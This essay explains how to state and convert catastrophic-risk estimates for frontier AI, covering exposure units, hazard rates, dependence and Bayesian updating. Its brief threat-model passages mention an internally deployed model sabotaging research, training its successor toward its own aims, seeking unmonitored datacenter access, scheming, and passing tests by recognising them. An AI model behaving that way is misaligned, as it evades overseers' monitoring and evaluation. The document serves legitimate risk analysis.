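# Units and Time Horizons for Expressing Catastrophic-Risk Estimates from Frontier AI

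## What a catastrophic-risk figure must state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The companies that build them, the officials who regulate them and outside forecasters now often express the systems' dangers as probabilities. A catastrophic-risk estimate is an estimated probability of a very harmful event, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Engineers in older industries have for decades stated similar estimates per unit of operation, such as a reactor-year in nuclear power or a flight-hour in aviation. AI has no settled unit yet. Published figures refer variously to a training run, a model, a month of one company's operations, a calendar year, or the whole period before some date.

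The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, asks that each failure that could bring down a large airplane have an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight-hour. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 policy proposal from a group of AI forecasters, suggests requiring each AI company to keep the existential risk it incurs below 1% per month. The AI limit is certainly loose, as the group admits, but the ten-million-fold ratio between the two numbers doesn't measure how much looser it is. The FAA limit covers a single way of failing in one airplane over an hour, while the AI limit covers every route to disaster from a whole company over a month.

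A risk figure has a definite meaning once its author specifies seven things: the harmful event and its severity threshold; the exposure unit, which is the period or piece of activity that carries the risk; the horizon, which is the total time or number of exposures over which the risk adds up; the source of the risk; the assumptions behind the figure; whether the figure is absolute or marginal; and whose uncertainty it expresses.

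| Part | Aviation limit (FAA) | Proposed AI limit (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Irreversible AI takeover, at a point still open to dispute |
| Exposure unit | One hour of flight | One month of one company's operation |
| Horizon | The operating life of all airplanes of the type | In the group's example, the climb from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts |
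| Source | One failure condition in the airplane's systems | One company, out of an assumed three |
| Assumptions | Approved design, operation and maintenance | The safety rules are in force |
| Absolute or marginal | Absolute | No baseline given, so presumably absolute |
| Whose uncertainty | The manufacturer's analysis, subject to the regulator's finding | A weighted average of outside assessors' estimates |

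### The event and its severity

"Catastrophic" means different things in different fields. In aviation, two deaths are enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves the word for widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order, and treats existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset. A 1% chance of catastrophe could therefore refer to two deaths or to several million, a difference of about six orders of magnitude.

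Loss of control is harder to define than a number of deaths, because an AI takeover would probably consist of many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. The AI Futures Project contrasts late thresholds, such as more than a billion people dead, with early ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own datacenter. The group leans towards early thresholds because governments may have lost the power to intervene long before a late one, but it concedes that early thresholds are vaguer and may be harder to agree on. A forecaster should also give a higher probability for the early threshold than for the late one, because some takeovers that begin will stall.

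A risk figure must also state which harms it counts, by location and by cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that US nuclear regulators assess the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. They think the territory for AI may have to be the whole world, since AI companies sell their services everywhere. They also think a threshold should specify which kinds of causation count. At a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have occurred without the model. A stricter rule could count only direct effects, which would include a death caused by a malicious user but exclude the hardship of a worker who loses a job to AI.

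### Probability, frequency, rate and expected harm

Suppose that one type of AI-assisted attack kills 10,000 people each time it happens, and analysts expect two such attacks per century worldwide. Two per century, or 0.02 per year, is a frequency, which is a count of events over a long period. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the danger never changes, the hazard rate is also 0.02 per year. But it could be 0.005 this year and jump to 0.05 when a more capable model appears, and the average for the century would not show the jump. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that has no units and needs a time horizon. At a constant 0.02 per year, the probability of at least one attack is about 2% over one year and about 18% over ten. Expected harm is the frequency times the harm per event, here 200 deaths per year.

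Engineers often use the word "risk" for that last quantity. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, describes risk as probability multiplied by consequences, which gives euros per year when the damage is financial. The product is convenient for comparing safety measures, but it hides the scale and likelihood of a catastrophe, which matter most. An accident that kills 200 people every year and an event that kills 200 million people once in a million years both have an expected harm of 200 deaths per year. Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) keeps likelihood and consequences separate by defining risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. It also extends the definition to include uncertainty about the likelihoods themselves.

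Airlines fly enough hours for an analyst to check an estimated accident rate against observed accidents. An irreversible AI takeover can happen only once, so a probability for it can't be checked that way and expresses somebody's degree of belief. The reader needs to know whose belief it is and how far the assessors disagree. Ten assessors who all answer 1% produce the same average as nine who answer 0.1% and one who answers 9.1%, but in the second case it would be worth finding out what the tenth assessor knows.

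Regulation does not require companies to disclose this information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. A company may therefore describe a risk as "moderate", which readers cannot convert into any other unit without a stated time horizon and severity scale.

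### Exposure unit and horizon

Omitting the exposure unit does more damage than any other omission. A bare "1%" illustrates this if we assume constant risk, independent exposures, and 20 large training runs a year across the industry.

| What "1%" means | Chance within one year | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per training run | 18% | Near certainty |
| 1% per year | 1% | 63% |
| 1% per century | 0.01% | 1% |

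The readings range from an industry that no government could tolerate, in the first, to one that most people would accept without much thought, in the last. The 20 runs are only an illustration, and constant risk and independence are doubtful assumptions for AI, but a reader given only "1%" cannot tell which row to start from.

Risk is easier to assess over a short period, but a longer period captures more of it. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which fits the yearly business cycle, and they note that a shorter period calls for a stricter limit because it contains a smaller share of the total risk. They also note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month window could close before the harm appears. Their example involves two periods that people who produce risk figures seldom separate. One is the period of exposure, such as the year in which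 a company offers a model to the public. The other is how long afterwards a resulting harm still counts. A figure "per year" could mean harm that occurs in the year, or harm from whatever the company did in the year, whenever it occurs.

### Training runs and deployments

Unlike a year, the units specific to AI need some explanation, because a model can expose the world to danger at three different stages.

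A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output. In a training run, a company's computers adjust the weights, often over weeks or months, until the model performs well. The company may be making a new model or substantially reworking an old one. Exposure to risk begins before any customer sees the result, because the model may turn out more capable than its makers expected, and because someone can steal the weights once they exist. AI Futures Project thinks companies may need explicit plans for unexpectedly capable models.

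Deployment means putting a model to use. In internal deployment, only the developer has access. Its staff may use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Few people use it, but it may work close to the company's most sensitive systems. AI Futures Project is concerned that a model deployed this way could sabotage AI research, train its successor to serve its own aims, or seek unmonitored access to the datacenter. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release.

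External deployment opens the model to customers or the general public. It can then have millions of users, some of them malicious, and outsiders connect it to tools and tasks that the developer never tested. The form of release also matters, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

Each stage suits a different unit. Training runs are separate events, so they can be counted. Internal deployment is continuous, so hours or months of operation suit it better. For external deployment, the number of users or queries may track the danger better than elapsed time. Koessler and colleagues place much of the risk in a few big decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, which would make the decision a natural unit. But the decision is a poor unit for internal deployment, since a company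 may expand a model's internal use in small steps without ever making one big decision. A figure "per model" is ambiguous because most models pass through all three stages, and an assessment of the public release may leave out the months of internal use before it.

### The source of the risk and the assumptions

Estimates of the risk from one model, one company and the whole industry will differ even if everyone agrees about the danger. If an industry has three companies and each runs an independent 1% risk in a given month, the industry runs almost 3%. A figure also depends on which causes it covers. Koessler and colleagues recount that US regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers combined. The old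 limits added up to 90 in a million, so the total permitted risk hardly changed, but a reader who saw only the 30 and the 100 might think it had more than tripled.

A conditional probability is the chance of an event if some particular thing is true, while an unconditional probability takes account of every way the future may go. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that AI will surpass human experts by 2050, and a 10% chance of catastrophe by then if it does. If catastrophe is impossible otherwise, its unconditional probability is 6%. Either 10% or 6% could honestly be given as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. In its worked example, AI Futures Project gives a 75% chance of takeover if AI development proceeds at full speed and about 40% under its proposed safety regime. Both figures are conditional. To forecast what will happen, the group would also have to say how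 likely each course is.

The most important assumption in developers' own assessments is about safeguards. Risk managers separate inherent risk, the level before safeguards, from residual risk, the level with safeguards in place. The world faces the residual risk if the safeguards work, but something closer to the inherent risk if a user gets round them or a thief takes the weights. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a 2026 paper, criticises company thresholds that leave unclear whether they concern a model's raw capability or its capability when particular people use it. A model that can automate an expert's attack on a well-defended target may be of little help to a novice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks, define risk tiers and thresholds differently, so two companies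 can both report "high" and mean different things.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of an event. Marginal risk is how much a model adds to that chance, compared with a stated baseline without the model. If the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% per year without a model and 1.2% with it, the absolute risk is 1.2% and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

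For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer the marginal figure, with good reason, since an absolute figure would attribute to the developer attacks that criminals would have carried out anyway. But they insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For a danger that only AI can create, such as a system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero and the marginal and absolute figures are equal, but only if the baseline excludes other companies' AI.

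Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines, comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Microsoft's framework considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model provides over existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

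The objection has force because such a baseline moves. If ten models are released one after another and each adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of that cyberattack, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.2 points over the previous model while the absolute risk climbs from 1% to 3%. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Including competitors' expected models in the baseline makes it worse, since each company could then excuse its own recklessness by citing the recklessness it expects from others. A baseline fixed at a date, such as the world before general-purpose AI, would not move, but nobody can observe that world any more, and estimates of what would have happened in it rest on less evidence every year.

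## Converting a risk figure from one period to another

The AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 1% a month and a forecaster's estimate of "10% within ten years" cover different periods, so a reader has to convert one before comparing them. The algebra is short, but every conversion also requires an assumption about how the risk is distributed over time. For AI, that assumption usually affects the result more than the algebra does.

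### Repeated exposures of equal risk

Suppose each month carries the same probability p of catastrophe, and the outcome of one month has no bearing on the next. The world gets through a month with probability 1 − p. To get through n months it must get through every one of them, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so its chance is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

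P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the risk is 1% a month, the chance of a safe year is 0.99^12, or 88.6%, so the yearly risk is 11.4%. The chance of a safe decade is 0.99^120, or about 30%, so the ten-year risk is about 70%. The same formula works for training runs or flights, as long as they are equally risky and independent. AI exposures often aren't independent, and those cases need separate treatment.

A common shortcut is naive multiplication, which takes p times n as the answer.

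| Months at 1% each | Product | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 5.9% |
| 12 | 12% | 11.4% |
| 24 | 24% | 21.4% |
| 60 | 60% | 45.3% |
| 120 | 120% | 70.1% |

Multiplying the risk per period by the number of periods gives too high a figure for the whole span. For example, a year in which the event happens in both March and September is counted twice. Such overlaps are rare when the total risk is small. Over many periods with a small risk in each, a product of 10% corresponds to a true probability of about 9.5%, and a product of 50% to about 39%.

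Rougier, a statistician, offers a rule of thumb on a University of Bristol blog that a risk can be multiplied in proportion to the length of the period only if the starting and resulting probabilities are both 10% or less. A 1.5% risk over five years then becomes 6% over twenty. A 25% annual risk is far above the limit, and multiplying it would give 125% over five years instead of the correct 76%.

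The product is still meaningful as the expected number of events. The US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States* multiplies a yearly rate by a number of years to get an expected number of earthquakes, then uses a formula to find the probability of one or more. *Different Probability Maps*, another USGS page, gives the example of a home with a 1-in-100 chance of flooding each year. Over 50 years, the owner should expect 0.5 floods and has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. An expected 1.2 AI-assisted cyberattacks per decade would be useful to know because such attacks can recur, but an expected 1.2 irreversible takeovers is meaningless because such a takeover could happen only once.

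### Hazard in continuous time

A model in constant use poses a continuous risk, so it is often easier to work with the hazard rate, λ. If the horizon T is divided into very short slices of length Δt, the chance of catastrophe in one slice is about λΔt, and the chance of getting through all the slices without one is the product of the terms (1 − λΔt). As the slices shrink, that product approaches exp(−λT).

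Nothing in the argument requires λ to stay the same. If each slice has its own λ, the exponents simply add up, and their sum over the horizon is the cumulative hazard, H. In general, then:

P = 1 − exp(−H)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of limits on AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which makes H equal to 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe about 11%. The exact figure is 11.3%, slightly below the 11.4% above, because a hazard of 0.01 a month produces a monthly probability of 0.995% rather than 1%. The difference is trivial here but grows with the hazard. Because a hazard is a rate, it can exceed 1. Gan's scenario ends with a hazard of 1.20 a month, which would produce a 70% probability of catastrophe if it lasted a full month.

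Cumulative hazards add across periods, so the H for two years is the H for the first plus the H for the second. Probabilities don't add this way, and comparing them can misrepresent how much a safeguard reduces the hazard. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.386. A safeguard that halved the hazard at every moment would halve H to 0.693, which corresponds to a probability of 50% rather than 37.5%. AI Futures Project expects its safety regime to lower the probability from 75% to about 40%. This cuts the probability by slightly less than half, but it requires H to fall from 1.386 to 0.511, a 63% reduction in cumulative hazard.

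### From a long period to a short one

Running the first formula backwards gives the risk per period from the risk over the whole horizon:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to 1.05% a year. Dividing by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for most purposes, but division fails for large risks, as multiplication does. A 75% risk over 18 months is equivalent to 7.4% a month, while division gives 4.2%.

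The conversion is exact only if the hazard is constant, which is an assumption made by the person doing the conversion. A forecaster who gives 10% for the next ten years may have no view about which years are riskiest, or may strongly believe that the early ones are nearly safe. If the forecaster believes the hazard doubles every year, the total is still 10%, but the risk in the first year is about 0.01%, roughly a hundredth of the converted figure of 1.05%, and the risk over the first five years is 0.3% instead of 5.1%. An official who used "1.05% a year" to decide what to do this year would be relying on a figure the forecaster never gave and might reject.

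A constant hazard also implies that exposure continues indefinitely. At 1% a month for 50 years, catastrophe is almost certain. But the danger could end for some other reason, such as a lasting technical solution or an effective ban. Suppose the monthly hazard of catastrophe is 0.01 and the monthly rate at which the danger ends for good is 0.04. Catastrophe then comes first only one time in five, so its probability never rises above 20%, however long the horizon. Gan makes the simplest assumption of this kind, that the danger is over once AI outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model counts hazard only until then, so stretching its monthly figures over a decade would be a mistake.

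### When the hazard changes

The hazard from AI is likely to change, since models become more capable and safeguards may improve. As an illustration, the hazard could be 0.1% in the first year and double every year, although nobody has measured such a rate.

| Year | Hazard during the year | Cumulative hazard (H) | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.10% |
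| 2 | 0.2% | 0.003 | 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.007 | 0.70% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.015 | 1.49% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.031 | 3.05% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 1.023 | 64% |

Holding the first year's hazard constant would give a five-year risk of 0.5%, about a sixth of the true 3.05%. Over ten years it would give 1%, while the true figure is 64%. These errors are much larger than the error from multiplying the annual risk by the number of years instead of compounding it.

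An annual average gives the correct five-year total but misleads about the risk in individual years. Here the average hazard is 0.62% a year, which is six times the hazard in the first year and less than half of the hazard in the fifth. If the sequence were reversed, so that the hazard started at 1.6% and halved each year as safeguards improved, the average would still be 0.62% and the five-year probability would still be 3.05%. A government has time to prepare in the rising case because more than half the risk comes in the last year. When the hazard falls, more than half comes in the first year, so preparations that take three years would come too late for most of it.

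Gan's scenario has a much steeper rise. It starts from AI Futures Project's 75% figure for full-speed development, which the group expects to last 18 months, and assumes that the hazard climbs with capability. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month on the first day to 1.20 a month on the last, with three quarters of the cumulative hazard falling in roughly the last three months. The average is 0.077 a month, which is about sixteen times the hazard on the first day and one sixteenth of the hazard on the last. Extending the starting hazard over all 18 months would give a total risk of 8%. These numbers follow from judgments and a chosen curve, so they are not evidence that the danger will be concentrated at the end, but they show that a 75% forecast is compatible with very low risk in the first month.

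Figures for later periods are also conditional on survival, because the hazard rate applies only if the catastrophe has not happened yet. In the doubling example, a world that reaches the tenth year faces a 40% risk during it. But the chance of reaching the tenth year is only 60%, so today's probability of a catastrophe in that year is 24%. Adding up the ten conditional yearly risks gives 87%, well above the true ten-year risk of 64%. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe in about the first 15 months is 29%. A world that gets that far still faces a 65% risk in the last three months, so it would be a serious mistake to take reassurance from the 15 safe months.

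"1% a month in 2030" could be a forecast of the monthly risk in 2030 if the catastrophe hasn't happened by then, or today's estimate of the chance that it happens in a given month of 2030. The two readings barely differ while the accumulated risk is small. If the risk on the first reading stays at 1% a month, the risk on the second is 0.3% for the last month of the tenth year.

### Return periods and the "100-year flood"

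Hydrologists and earthquake engineers often express a rate as a return period, the average number of years between events of a given size, which is one divided by the annual probability. USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* explains that ground shaking with a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years has a return period of about 475 years, and shaking with a 2% chance in 50 years has one of about 2,475. In answer to a reader's question, it also explains that a 10% chance in 50 years does not mean a 100% chance in 500. The compounding formula gives 65%, while USGS gets 63% using a pencil-and-paper shortcut.

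The best-known return period is the "100-year flood", a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. The US government based its national flood insurance on this flood in the 1960s, according to USGS's *100-Year flood* (2010). Such floods come once in 100 years on average, but each year starts with the same 1% chance, as USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains. People took the name to mean that the floods come on a schedule. USGS's *Floods* opens with the typical version of this error, that a town flooded last year is safe for the next 99.

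At a constant rate, the chance of at least one event within a single return period is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. A century therefore has a 37% chance of no 100-year flood and about a 26% chance of two or more, so it is also a mistake to think that one must occur every 100 years. USGS now prefers the term "1-percent annual exceedance probability", which is awkward but less likely to be read as a schedule. A catastrophe risk of 1% a month has a return period of 100 months, and a politician who heard it described as "one catastrophe every eight years" could easily conclude that none would happen for eight years.

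Return periods are more seriously flawed when the hazard changes over time. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, consider a flood that would occur once in 100 years on average if the climate stayed as it was in 2015. In the climate of 2065 it might occur once in 90 years, and in that of 2100 once in 70. To calculate the risk to a dike over a 50-year life, an engineer therefore needs to know which 50 years. Redefining the return period as the expected wait until the next such flood doesn't help much, because that wait also depends on conditions long after the dike has gone out of use.

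In their hypothetical dike example, flood levels drift upwards slightly each year, and water has a 5% chance of topping 11.5 metres at some time between 2015 and 2064. The expected wait for such a flood is 251 years if the drift continues after 2064 and 788 years if it stops then, although the risk over the dike's working life is 5% either way. In a constant climate, a 5% risk over 50 years would always mean an expected wait, or return period, of 975 years.

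Rootzén and Katz propose that engineers state the probability for a whole dated period, as in "5% for 2015–2064", along with a limit on the risk in the worst single year. Both measures would suit AI risk estimates. "3% between 2027 and 2031, with no year above 1.6%" is only a few words longer than "0.6% a year", and it shows that the risk varies from year to year.

### Poisson models of frequency and loss

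The usual model for events with a constant average rate is the Poisson process, in which events occur one at a time and the number in one period doesn't affect the number in any other. If n is the expected number of events over a horizon, the probability of exactly k events is exp(−n) × n^k / k!. The chance of no event (k = 0) is therefore exp(−n), and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−n). The process is memoryless, so the chance of an event next year is the same after a quiet century as after a disaster last week. Real events often break these assumptions. Earthquakes set off aftershocks, for example, and USGS removes them from its catalogue before estimating rates, partly because the model requires independent events.

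Insurers also need to know how large the losses will be, so they use the compound Poisson model. In this model, events arrive as a Poisson process, and each causes a loss whose size is drawn at random from a distribution. The average total loss over a period is the event rate times the length of the period times the average loss per event.

The AI-assisted attack in the earlier example happens 0.02 times a year and kills 10,000 people. If instead nine in ten such attacks kill 1,000 people and one in ten kills 91,000, the average is still 10,000 deaths per attack and the expected harm is still 200 deaths a year. The chance of at least one attack in a decade also stays at 18%. But if "catastrophe" means more than 50,000 deaths, only a tenth of the attacks qualify, so the rate of catastrophes is 0.002 a year and the chance of at least one in a decade is 2%. The compound model can therefore convert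 a figure from one severity threshold to another, given the distribution of deaths per attack.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply this model to frontier AI. The obvious way to estimate the rate is to divide the number of past events by the years of observation, but this gives zero for a catastrophe that has never happened. They therefore want one group to write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters to estimate the frequency and cost of each. They recognise that the simplest version of the model is limited, because the worst losses may grow over time and new kinds of risk may start at different dates. If the start dates differ, each kind of risk needs its own rate, counted from when it began.

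The model fits irreversible catastrophes even less well, because a takeover or extinction leaves no sequence of losses to add up and no average interval between events. An insurer can recover the costs of a bad year from later premiums, but not after human extinction. The chance of a first event is still meaningful, and 1 − exp(−H) still gives it.

A changing hazard is easier to accommodate, at least in theory. In one version of the Poisson process, the rate varies with the date, and the same formula applies with H in place of n. But that version still assumes the rate for every date is fixed in advance, and the hazard from AI will depend on what people do in the meantime. In Gan's model, it depends on how capable the current model is, how fast the company is advancing and how much safety research has accumulated. A year's delay therefore changes the later hazards, and an alarming accident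 might also change them if it prompted a company to slow down.

Carpenter and colleagues offer one argument for a memoryless rate. A scheming AI, meaning one that hides its aims until it can act on them, would avoid making its next move predictable from its last. This is a fair point about what observers could learn from past misbehaviour, but it gives much less support to a constant hazard. An AI that waits for a good opportunity will act more often as opportunities improve, and they probably improve with every increase in its abilities and access.

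## Why repeated exposures cannot simply be multiplied

The compounding formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, works only if the exposures are independent. Deployments of an AI model rarely meet that condition, because they all depend on the same unknown facts about the model, such as whether it has a dangerous flaw that every copy would share.

A figure such as "0.1% per deployment" can combine chance variation with uncertainty about the rate. With a die known to be fair, the only uncertainty is chance variation, because a gambler knows that sixes come up one time in six but can't predict which throws will produce them. A gambler who suspects that the die is loaded is also uncertain about the rate. Chance variation tends to average out over many throws, but uncertainty about the rate doesn't, because every throw uses the same die.

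### One figure per deployment, two totals

As an invented example, suppose assessors think there is a 1% chance that a class of models, such as all those built by a certain method, carries a 10% risk of catastrophe per deployment, and a 99% chance that it carries no risk. The first deployment then carries a risk of 1% × 10%, or 0.1%.

For fifty deployments, the compounding has to happen inside the dangerous case:

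P = 0.01 × (1 − 0.9^50) = 0.995%, or about 1.0%

An analyst who knew only the 0.1% and assumed independence would get 4.9%.

| Deployments | Actual chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance if deployments were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.65% | 1.00% |
| 20 | 0.88% | 1.98% |
| 50 | 0.99% | 4.88% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 63% |

The actual risk can never exceed 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the models are harmless however often anyone deploys them. Dividing a total risk evenly among deployments also gives the wrong answer. If fifty deployments together carry a risk of about 1.0%, dividing it evenly gives 0.02% each, a fifth of the true risk of the first deployment.

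If the catastrophes can recur, their expected number is 0.05 under either assumption. Under independence, that mostly means a 5% chance of a single catastrophe, while in the two-class case it means a 1% chance of about five. An insurer or emergency service that prepared for one disaster at a time would be badly placed in the two-class case, even though the chance of needing to respond at all is lower.

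### Limits that hold under any dependence

Often nobody knows how closely a set of exposures are linked. Two limits on the chance of at least one catastrophe hold regardless:

largest single probability ≤ P ≤ sum of all the probabilities

The total risk is at its lower limit when the other catastrophes occur only when the most likely one also does, and at its upper limit when no two can happen together. For fifty deployments that each carry a 0.1% risk, the limits are 0.1% and 5%, a range that includes both 1.0% and 4.9%. For three companies that each run a 1% risk in a month, the limits are 1% and 3%.

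If the individual figures are right, naive multiplication therefore gives a safe ceiling on the total risk, though not a correct estimate of it. A regulator who could tolerate a 5% risk from the fifty deployments wouldn't need to study how their risks depend on one another. The ceiling is useless when the sum passes 100%.

Safeguards need the opposite calculation, because all of them must fail for a catastrophe to get past them. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both systems miss one dangerous action in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same actions, both miss one in 100. Dependence between safeguards can therefore make the risk a hundred times higher than the independent figure, even though dependence between deployments can make the total risk lower.

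### Common causes

Software engineers have studied this problem in systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams in the hope that the versions won't fail together. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that this approach makes systems somewhat more reliable than a single version. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, report that the gain is much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. Separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for all of them.

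Hard inputs can make monitors fail together even if the teams never speak to each other. Suppose one dangerous action in ten is hard to recognise, and each of the two monitors misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each still misses 1% overall. But 1% of the hard actions get past both monitors, which is one in 1,000 of all dangerous actions, ten times the rate for independent monitors.

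Shared weights are the most obvious common cause in AI. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat the others'. Shared training data could also link models from different companies. If a dangerous ability comes from text that every developer uses, switching to a competitor's model may not remove it. This link is weaker because developers filter the data and train on it differently.

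Risk from shared infrastructure can compound over time while hardly depending on the number of deployments. Suppose fifty deployments rely on one monitoring service that has a 0.1% chance of collapsing in any month, and that a collapse always leads to catastrophe. Together, the fifty carry the same 0.1% monthly risk as one deployment alone. Each month brings a new chance of collapse, however, so the risk compounds to about 1.2% over a year. "Per month" is therefore a much better exposure unit for this risk than "per deployment". Risk from a flaw in the weights does not compound properly over either unit.

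### What safe deployments teach

A deployment without a catastrophe makes it less likely that the model is dangerous, since only dangerous models cause catastrophes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, describes the usual way to calculate this, in which assessors state their initial belief about the failure rate and then update it with Bayes' theorem as results come in.

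In the two-class example, a dangerous model would get through twenty deployments with probability 0.9^20, or 12.2%. A harmless one would always get through. After twenty safe deployments, the probability that the class is dangerous is therefore:

(0.01 × 0.122) / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99) = 0.123%

The risk from the next deployment is a tenth of that, about 0.012%, or one-eighth of the original 0.1%. The estimate fell because the assessors learned more about which kind of model they probably have, not because the models changed.

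How much they learn from safe deployments depends on the level of risk they thought possible. Suppose instead that they saw a 10% chance that the model carries a 1% risk per deployment. The first deployment would still carry a 0.1% risk, but twenty safe deployments would lower the risk of the next only to 0.083%, because a model with a 1% risk has an 82% chance of getting through twenty deployments safely. The total risk over fifty deployments would be 3.9%. Readers who are given only "0.1% per deployment", without the belief behind it, cannot tell whether that total is 1.0%, 3.9% or 4.9%.

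The assumption that the safe class carries no risk is also optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts that a simple protection program might have no faults, but rejects that possibility for self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complicated job. If the "harmless" models in the example actually carried a 0.01% risk per deployment, the risk after twenty safe deployments would be 0.022% instead of 0.012%, and it would never fall below 0.01%, however long the safe record.

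Developers can use this learning to limit the damage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a method by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages and uses safe operation at each stage as evidence for the safety of the next. In the two-class example, launching all fifty deployments at once gives an expected 0.05 catastrophes. Launching them one at a time, and stopping for good after the first catastrophe, cuts that to 0.01 but leaves the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1.0%. Staging therefore does not reduce the risk of an irreversible takeover unless smaller failures give warning first.

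### When a safe record stops counting

Twenty safe deployments are evidence about one class of models in one kind of use. If a new model has its own independent 1% chance of being dangerous, its first deployment carries a 0.1% risk regardless of its predecessor's record. The total risk from fifty deployments therefore depends on how many different models they involve. Fifty such models deployed once each would carry a 4.9% risk, the figure for independent deployments, and ten models deployed five times each would carry 4.0%.

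Most new models resemble the old ones to some degree, so evidence about the old ones partly carries over. Assessors also have to decide how much evidence carries over when a model is put to a new use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving system that has proved reliable in autumn and winter and then has to drive the same roads in spring and summer, when dangerous situations occur with different frequencies. The paper's method lets assessors reuse the old evidence only to the extent that they are confident the new conditions are no worse.

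If assessors think there is even a 10% chance that the twenty safe deployments have no bearing on the new model or use, the estimated risk of the next deployment nearly doubles, from 0.012% for an unchanged model to 0.021% (0.9 × 0.012% + 0.1 × 0.1%). With AI the doubt should often be larger than 10%, because a new model may have abilities that the old one lacked, and a customer may create a new danger by giving an old model access to new tools.

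If a dangerous model recognises every test and behaves well until the test is over, it passes as reliably as a harmless one, so the risk of a real deployment stays at 0.1% however many tests it passes. If it recognises only half of the tests, twenty clean results lower the risk to 0.036%, three times the figure that an assessor who trusted the tests would report. Real deployments are better evidence, but a model that would misbehave only when given a particular opportunity might behave well in those too.

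### How little a clean record proves

Assessors who don't trust their prior beliefs can ask how high the failure rate could be, given a record without failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have seen no cases of a particular complication in n operations take about 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate, p. This "rule of three" comes from setting the chance of n operations without the complication, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5%. For small p, that gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

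Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule to more than 30 trials. For twenty, the exact formula gives an upper limit on the risk of 14%, so twenty safe deployments don't rule out the 10% risk that the assessors feared; that would take 29. The figure of 0.012% looks very optimistic beside that 14%, and most of the gap comes from the assessors' initial belief that the models were 99% likely to be harmless. Without a good basis for that belief, there is no good basis for the 0.012% figure.

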